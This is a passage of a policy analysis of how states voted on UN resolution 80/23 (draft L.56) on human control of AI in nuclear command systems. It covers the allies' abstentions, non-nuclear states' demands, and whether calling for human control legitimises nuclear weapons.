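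Japan voted the same way as Switzerland on both paragraphs but abstained on the resolution as a whole. Its complaint about balance can explain why it abstained on the list of flaws, but not why it abstained on the whole text, which two governments with the same complaint supported.

### Did the wording go too far?

The allies had some reason to find L.56 more demanding than the texts they had accepted elsewhere, such as the Seoul Blueprint, because L.56 applies to the whole command system.

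NATO members also had a more direct interest in the wording than Japan or Australia did. All except France take part in the alliance's nuclear planning, and several reportedly host American nuclear bombs that their own pilots would deliver in a war. A demand covering all of nuclear command might therefore apply to procedures they have a role in. However, no ally raised this publicly, and Belgium, one of the reported hosts, voted to keep the subject on the agenda.

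The sponsors had already softened the draft, but no NATO member voted for the revised version. Switzerland praised the sponsors for "better focusing and balancing the text" to broaden support. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

The call to publish nuclear policy probably also didn't deter many of the allies. On the same day, the committee voted on L.4, Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament. Introducing it, Japan said that one of the year's main changes was an emphasis on transparency and accountability by nuclear-weapon states. South Korea and 24 of the 29 non-nuclear NATO members (all but Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) co-sponsored L.4, according to the UN General Assembly record. L.4 does not ask for a policy on AI in nuclear command, but these governments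 were willing to ask nuclear powers for more openness. L.4 also calls for a world without nuclear weapons, so they cannot have objected much to the aim of elimination in L.56.

South Korea is the ally most likely to have objected to the wording. Despite its work on rules for military AI, it was the only one of the 31 to vote against the paragraph on AI's flaws. If it had only wanted to avoid opposing the United States, it could have abstained on that paragraph like the others. After the vote, its delegate discussed only L.55, a disarmament draft from the New Agenda Coalition, so the reason for its objection is unknown. South Korea probably did not object to human control of nuclear command systems in itself, because it reportedly supported wording on that at the 2026 NPT conference.

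### Would the allies vote against their protectors?

US allies do not simply vote with the United States. On 31 October, the United States was one of three states that opposed Egypt's draft on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, while every other NATO member voted for it, as did Japan, South Korea and Australia. Japan, South Korea and 11 of the non-nuclear NATO members also voted for the draft on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, which the United States opposed. The United States voted against resolution 80/58, the general text on military AI, but no non-nuclear NATO member opposed it or abstained.

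France and the United Kingdom did not join the United States in opposing any of those three texts, but they did join it in opposing L.55 and L.56. On L.55, all 29 non-nuclear NATO members and South Korea also voted no, while Japan and Australia abstained. US allies seem fairly free to disagree with the United States when France and the United Kingdom do not share its objection, but they are much more cautious when all three Western nuclear powers oppose a text about nuclear weapons.

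The uniformity of the NATO vote supports this explanation. All 29 governments abstained on L.56, both on the whole text and on the paragraph about AI's flaws, though they split 11 to 18 on the Middle East proliferation draft. If each had weighed AI's benefits and risks for itself, at least one or two would probably have reached the same conclusion as Australia, or as Austria and Ireland, which belong to the European Union but not to NATO. The 29 governments may have coordinated, although none has said so.

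US allies may have abstained because they agreed with the three powers, not because they were obeying them. Governments that base their defence on nuclear deterrence may also think that a debate on nuclear command, led by states that want to ban the weapons, is not in their interest. The votes would be the same in either case.

The allies' loyalty to the three powers can explain why they did not vote for L.56, but its milder content may be why they abstained rather than opposed it. South Korea considers one paragraph of L.55 "divisive" and says it creates a third category of NPT members. Switzerland had a similar doubt about that paragraph, though it voted for L.55 as a whole. L.56 does not single out the allies in this way, and Mexico had consulted widely on it.

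Belgium, Canada and Japan are the main exceptions, because their votes for the 2026 agenda paragraph put them at odds with all three powers. They evidently thought disagreeing about whether to hold another debate was an acceptable risk.

### Japan's record across the forums

| Date | Text | Nuclear wording | Japan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Political Declaration | None in the version that other states endorsed | Endorsed |
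| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Critical-actions wording | Endorsed |
| October 2025 | Draft of resolution 80/23, First Committee | Whole-system wording | Abstained |
| December 2025 | Resolution 80/58 on military AI | None | Did not oppose or abstain |
| February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | None | Endorsed |
| March 2026 | Joint working paper for the NPT conference | None | Joined as a member of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative |

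Japan has accepted every text in the table except L.56, the one on nuclear command. The United States, France and the United Kingdom had also endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, so Japan could accept it without differing from them. Japan's record is therefore weak evidence that it accepts critical-actions wording but objects to anything broader. L.56 was the first text on human control of nuclear weapons that put Japan's views on AI in conflict with its ties to Washington.

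The working paper is weak evidence of what Japan wants, because the group was split over L.56. But it does show that Japan did not use the most obvious opportunity before the NPT conference to promote human control through a group it belongs to.

Japan's explanation of its other votes suggests a motive for abstaining on L.56 that it did not mention. It voted against L.18, on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, because "engagement with nuclear weapon states is necessary" to change reality. It voted for L.17, on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, even though the three Western nuclear powers had asked for a vote on that text. Japan thus seems more willing to disagree with those powers about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, which it addresses as the only country to have suffered atomic bombing in war, than about measures they would have to carry out.

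Japan also tries to mediate between nuclear and non-nuclear states through its own resolution, which it has submitted every year since 1994. It needs votes from both groups, and abstaining on L.56 while praising Mexico avoided a quarrel with either. This motive is an inference, but it fits Japan's offer of further talks and its vote for the 2026 agenda, and it would help explain why Australia, which also relies on US protection, voted differently.

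Japan consults closely with other allies. Ten days before the vote, its disarmament ambassador, Ichikawa Tomiko, told the committee that Japan "fully aligns itself" with a joint statement on nuclear weapons that the Netherlands had delivered for a group of "Broadly Like Minded" countries (Ichikawa 2025). This makes some coordination more likely, but it does not prove that the group agreed on how to vote on L.56.

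Voting for L.56 would probably not have damaged Japan's alliance with the United States. In 2025 the United States abstained on Japan's resolution, citing its references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, and told the committee that this "in no way reflects" on its commitment to Japan. It gave Australia a similar assurance after opposing the test-ban resolution that Australia had introduced. But such disagreements are riskier for Japan than for the United States, especially since Japan has China, North Korea and Russia as neighbours.

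## What stronger wording do non-nuclear states want, and why?

Some states that voted for L.56, the draft of resolution 80/23, thought it was too weak. Egypt regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition, and Zimbabwe called for "total and uncompromised human control" until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted the draft to be more balanced between AI's risks and opportunities.

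The sponsors wanted people to control all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including the warnings and advice that come before a launch order. Many non-nuclear states also want no first use, lower alert levels, better verification and a legal ban on nuclear weapons, but they mostly pursue these aims in other texts. For them, human control is an interim measure, and some worry that asking for it implies that nuclear weapons are acceptable as long as humans fire them. The sponsors' answer to that worry kept the backing of most disarmament supporters and probably lost them little support among nuclear-armed states.

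### The sponsors and their choice of forum

Mexico led the work on the draft with five other states. Of its 16 final sponsors, nine are in Latin America or the Caribbean, according to the UN General Assembly record. Only one, Equatorial Guinea, is in Africa, although African states cast many of the votes in favour.

Mexico presented the text to the First Committee on 30 October 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico said it had consulted other delegations since July and had used their proposals in the draft. It welcomed the fact that the Non-Aligned Movement and several individual states had raised the same concern in the preceding days. It warned that if the Assembly did nothing, the risks could grow and lead to "a catastrophic scenario".

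Russia argued at the same meeting that such discussions should take place primarily among states with nuclear weapons. The sponsors had already addressed this point in the preamble, which recalls the final document of the UN's 1978 special session on disarmament. That document calls on all states to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, so that "the survival of humankind is not endangered". This is a good reason to include non-nuclear states, since a nuclear war would also affect states that did not fight in it, but it does not settle who should lead the discussions, which was Russia's main point.

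The General Assembly also suited the sponsors because no state has a veto there. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024) shows that some of them were frustrated with the other main forum. Egypt complained that first drafts tended to reflect the views of the non-nuclear majority, but then lost disarmament commitments under "intense pressure" from the nuclear-weapon states. Brazil, which later sponsored L.56, objected that some parties' views carried more weight than others'. Mexico did not give this frustration as a reason for going to the Assembly, but it probably contributed.

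### Why the launch decision was not enough

If a person must make the launch decision, a machine cannot start a nuclear war by itself. The sponsors also worried that a machine could mislead a person into starting one.

In the preamble of resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly says that as AI does more of the work in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), people may control and oversee less of it. That could distort the conditions in which leaders decide and leave them less time, particularly at critical stages "such as decision to launch". The harm would therefore be greatest at the launch decision, but the cause may be earlier, in a sensor network or a program that ranks options.

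Another paragraph of the preamble gives possible sources of the errors. A system may malfunction, an intruder may exploit it, or biases in its training data and design may make its results misleading. The paragraph somewhat loosely includes "automation biases" among these biases, though the term usually refers to an operator's tendency to trust a machine too readily. That tendency is still a good reason to look beyond the launch decision.

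Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, made a similar case on 29 November 2026 at a forum in New York held by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports his warning that AI's speed could leave less room for deliberation and de-escalation, and that AI could build bias and false information into military responses. Fausto added that governments must now track how their own complex systems behave as well as interpret other states' intentions. For example, a leader who receives an alert must judge both whether the enemy is attacking and whether the software is right.

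The argument about distortion is strong, because wording about the launch decision does not protect against a false warning. Fausto accepted that AI might also identify threats more accurately, but a more accurate system can still be wrong when an error could lead to a launch, and its good record may make officers less likely to check it.

The argument about time is less certain. If software can dismiss a false alarm in one minute instead of five, a leader gains four minutes. Whether anyone uses that time to think depends on the procedures and on whether the adversary's forces are also getting faster. Human control of the whole system would not solve the shortage of time either, because officers would be under more pressure if they had to check more steps in the same few minutes. Lower alert levels would address the shortage more directly, but the sponsors did not include them in the resolution.

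### Demands beyond human control

| Demand | Who has made it | Place in resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine on AI in NC3 | The sponsors of L.56 | Paragraph 2, with voluntary reporting |
| Regular reports on steps to dispose of the weapons | Arab parties to the NPT | None |
| No first use | Non-Aligned parties to the NPT | None |
| Lower alert levels | Cuba and other supporters of India's "Reducing nuclear danger" | None |
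| Experts to work on verifying disarmament | Brazil and Norway | None, though the preamble mentions AI's possible use in verification |
| A legal ban on nuclear weapons | Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Elimination is the stated goal, but the ban treaty is not mentioned |

**Published doctrine** has support beyond the disarmament movement. Australia, which relies on US nuclear protection, told the committee that the draft signalled a continuing expectation of "transparency on nuclear policies and doctrines". In 2024 the Arab parties to the NPT asked for much more than a statement of policy; they wanted periodic reports detailing verifiable steps to get rid of the weapons. The two demands are only loosely related, because a government could publish a good policy on AI without reducing its arsenal.

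**No first use** and **lower alert levels** are older demands that would also limit the damage from faulty software. At the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee, the Non-Aligned parties called on all nuclear-weapon states to promise no first use "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a qualification Mexico and its partners later used in L.56. Cuba sponsored "Reducing nuclear danger", India's resolution on lower alert levels. Neither demand depends on agreement about what AI is or how much human control is enough, which is an advantage over the wording in 80/23. But both would require more of nuclear-armed states, and India's resolution met far more opposition than L.56.

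**Legally binding rules** can take several forms. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty) already forbids the weapons for its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Non-Aligned Movement has proposed talks on a comprehensive nuclear weapons convention, and Mexico supports India's call for a convention against the use of nuclear weapons. All of these concern the weapons, whoever or whatever controls them. The Assembly does not call for a treaty on human control in resolution 80/23.

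The sponsors may have judged that a treaty on AI in NC3 was unrealistic. Some may also have been reluctant to negotiate detailed rules for running a nuclear command system while campaigning to abolish it. Mexico mentioned neither motive in its speech, and presented the absence of any new mechanism or process as a point in the draft's favour.

**Limits on AI in warning and advice** are the demand closest to the sponsors' own argument, though the sponsors did not ask for a ban. Zimbabwe (2025) came closer to doing so in its explanation of vote, saying that states should never let computers or AI make decisions "related to the launch of nuclear weapons". That wording could cover a decision to raise the alert level. Zimbabwe also wanted the weapons "impeccably and impenetrably safeguarded" from mistaken, accidental or malicious AI-related command, control or communications.

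Zimbabwe may have meant that states should keep AI out of NC3, or only that they should protect NC3 from AI errors. Cameroon's position sounds narrower. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* quotes Cameroon as saying that "no algorithm should ever decide the fate of humanity". Taken literally, that would allow an algorithm to advise the person who decides.

The Non-Aligned Movement clearly wants human control, but it is not clear what wording it wants for nuclear weapons. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October 2026 the movement insisted on keeping human control, in a debate about military AI in general. Its members include India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which voted for resolution 80/23. That may make it harder for the movement to agree on more detailed wording.

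**Verification** is the demand that is hardest to apply to human control. Brazil and Norway's 2025 draft set up a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, due to first meet in 2027. Disarmament inspectors can look for missiles and warheads. To verify human control, they would need to know whether an officer had examined the data behind an alert or merely passed the alert on, and no government is likely to open its NC3 system to outsiders. The sponsors of 80/23 therefore had to settle for published policies and voluntary reports, which can show what a government has promised but not whether it keeps the promise.

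### AI at the ban treaty's first review conference

The parties to the ban treaty opened their first review conference, chaired by South Africa, in New York on 30 November 2026. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that 75 states are members and another 26 have signed but not yet joined. The conference was due to end on 4 December with a final document setting out a plan for the next five years.

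According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, governments and other organisations raised concerns about "new risks from artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control systems", along with the modernisation of arsenals and the growing role of deterrence. But AI was not among Vietnam's priorities. Its ambassador, Do Hung Viet, who had presided over the NPT conference in May, asked the parties to recruit more members, raise awareness of the human cost of nuclear weapons and work more closely with the treaty's supporters.

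A limited search did not find the final document, so it is unclear whether the parties adopted any wording on AI. Such wording would have little direct effect on NC3, because none of the parties has nuclear weapons. They could call on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control, as many parties already had in the Assembly, but they would then be asking for safer control of weapons that their treaty bans. They can more easily use the risk of AI as another argument for abolition.

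UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message to the conference that the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons was the only guarantee that nobody would use them again (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). The sponsors of resolution 80/23 made the same point in the first line of their preamble.

### Does asking for human control legitimise nuclear weapons?

A state that demands human control of nuclear weapons seems to assume that someone will keep them. It may also imply that a nuclear strike is acceptable if a person has considered it properly. Humans decided on every nuclear attack so far, so keeping humans in charge hardly solves the problem for people who want to abolish the weapons.

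On 3 November 2025, three days after the committee vote, Zimbabwe said it had supported L.56 "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". It repeated that reducing nuclear risk is no substitute for disarmament, and it wanted the nuclear-weapon states to answer for their disarmament obligations at NPT review conferences. Zimbabwe also congratulated Mexico on the text, so its statement was more a condition on its support than a criticism of the sponsors. Still, the explanation suggests Zimbabwe thought others might misread its vote.

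At the NPT meeting in August 2024, Ireland's delegate rejected any account of nuclear threats that tried to legitimise a "responsible versus irresponsible" way of thinking about nuclear weapons. He was not discussing AI, but the point applies to human control because France, the United Kingdom and the United States presented the 2022 pledge as part of responsible conduct with nuclear weapons. Melissa Parke, ICAN's executive director, said at the ban treaty conference that nobody can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly, according to UA.News.

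A second, related worry is that risk reduction takes the place of disarmament. South Africa made this argument on 30 October 2025 about L.4, Japan's annual disarmament draft. According to the United Nations transcript, South Africa warned against arms control agreements that aim at "restrictions and restraint rather than reduction", and said that L.4 gave the nuclear-weapon states "a free pass" to continue as they were. A text on human control could have the same effect if governments that accepted it then cited it as evidence of progress on disarmament.

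A limited search did not show how Cuba, Iran or New Zealand explained their positions on L.56. Cuba and Iran expressed similar concerns about other drafts. Cuba praised the ban treaty because it "delegitimizes the existence of these weapons", which a demand for human control does not do by itself. Iran opposed L.4 partly because it thought the draft put non-proliferation ahead of disarmament, but it voted for L.56. Switzerland had reservations about the balance and clarity of L.56.

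### How the sponsors answered

Mexico told the committee that delegations should understand the measures in L.56 with the expectation that complete nuclear disarmament will follow. The sponsors wrote this expectation into the text by repeating the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" and affirming that risk reduction measures are "not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". They also wrote that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should contribute to risk reduction "in support of nuclear disarmament".

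This answers the second form of the worry well, because a government that presented its AI policy as a contribution to disarmament would be contradicting the resolution it cited. The wording makes that excuse harder to use, though it cannot make any government disarm.

It answers the first form less well. In the two paragraphs on AI's risks, the UN General Assembly describes the danger as "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use", which does not include a deliberate strike that a president has properly authorised. The first line of the preamble implies that any use is a danger, since it calls elimination the only absolute guarantee against it, but the Assembly never condemns a strike that humans have chosen. Zimbabwe does so in its statement, but only on its own behalf.

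In the preamble, the Assembly also "takes note" of the commitments of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In UN usage, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, though Australia read the passage roughly as support for existing commitments.

Most of the states likely to object seem to have accepted the answer. Ireland sponsored L.56 a year after rejecting the language of responsible possession. Austria also sponsored L.56, which is stronger evidence because Austria does not support every text that aims at elimination. It abstained on L.4, which also calls for a world without nuclear weapons, and complained that the draft's step-by-step approach had made no progress for nearly two decades.

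Disarmament campaigners were also broadly content. *First Committee Monitor*, where Reaching Critical Will wrote of "the bankruptcy of deterrence theory", presented Mexico's draft as an effort to help prevent a catastrophe. In a later issue, Bjertén and Varella welcomed the adoption of L.56 and did not suggest that it legitimised nuclear weapons.

The agreement was not complete. Fiji and Mongolia belong to the ban treaty but abstained on L.56, perhaps for reasons unrelated to legitimacy. Egypt also regretted that the text had become less ambitious, which suggests that some supporters accepted the final version as the best available but still wanted more.

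### What the answer cost

No nuclear-armed state voted for L.56, but there is little sign that the language on elimination was the reason. France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explained their votes, and none gave that language as a reason. RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states.

RSIS also gives two reasons for Pakistan's abstention. Pakistan argued that the resolution did not cover the full range of nuclear risks from AI, beyond those in NC3, and that it overlooked differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose about them. In the first argument, Pakistan was asking for a broader text, which fits its wish for limits on AI that could help an enemy find and attack its weapons. In the second, it was objecting to the call for published doctrine. Pakistan says it shares the goal of elimination, provided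 that states reach it through a universal and non-discriminatory convention, and neither argument concerns that goal.

The three Western powers had also accepted similar language before, in the Seoul Blueprint and in their own 2022 working paper. The link to disarmament may still have made them more suspicious of the sponsors, who belong to a treaty the three powers reject, but the proposal would have had the same sponsors without that phrase.

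The sponsors gave up more when they softened the draft during the consultations, and still no nuclear-armed state voted for it. But the concessions may have helped persuade the non-nuclear NATO members to abstain instead of voting against it.

A draft without the language on elimination would have been harder for states such as Austria, Ireland and Zimbabwe to support. It would probably not have won over any nuclear-armed state, since all the known objections from nuclear-armed states would still have applied.
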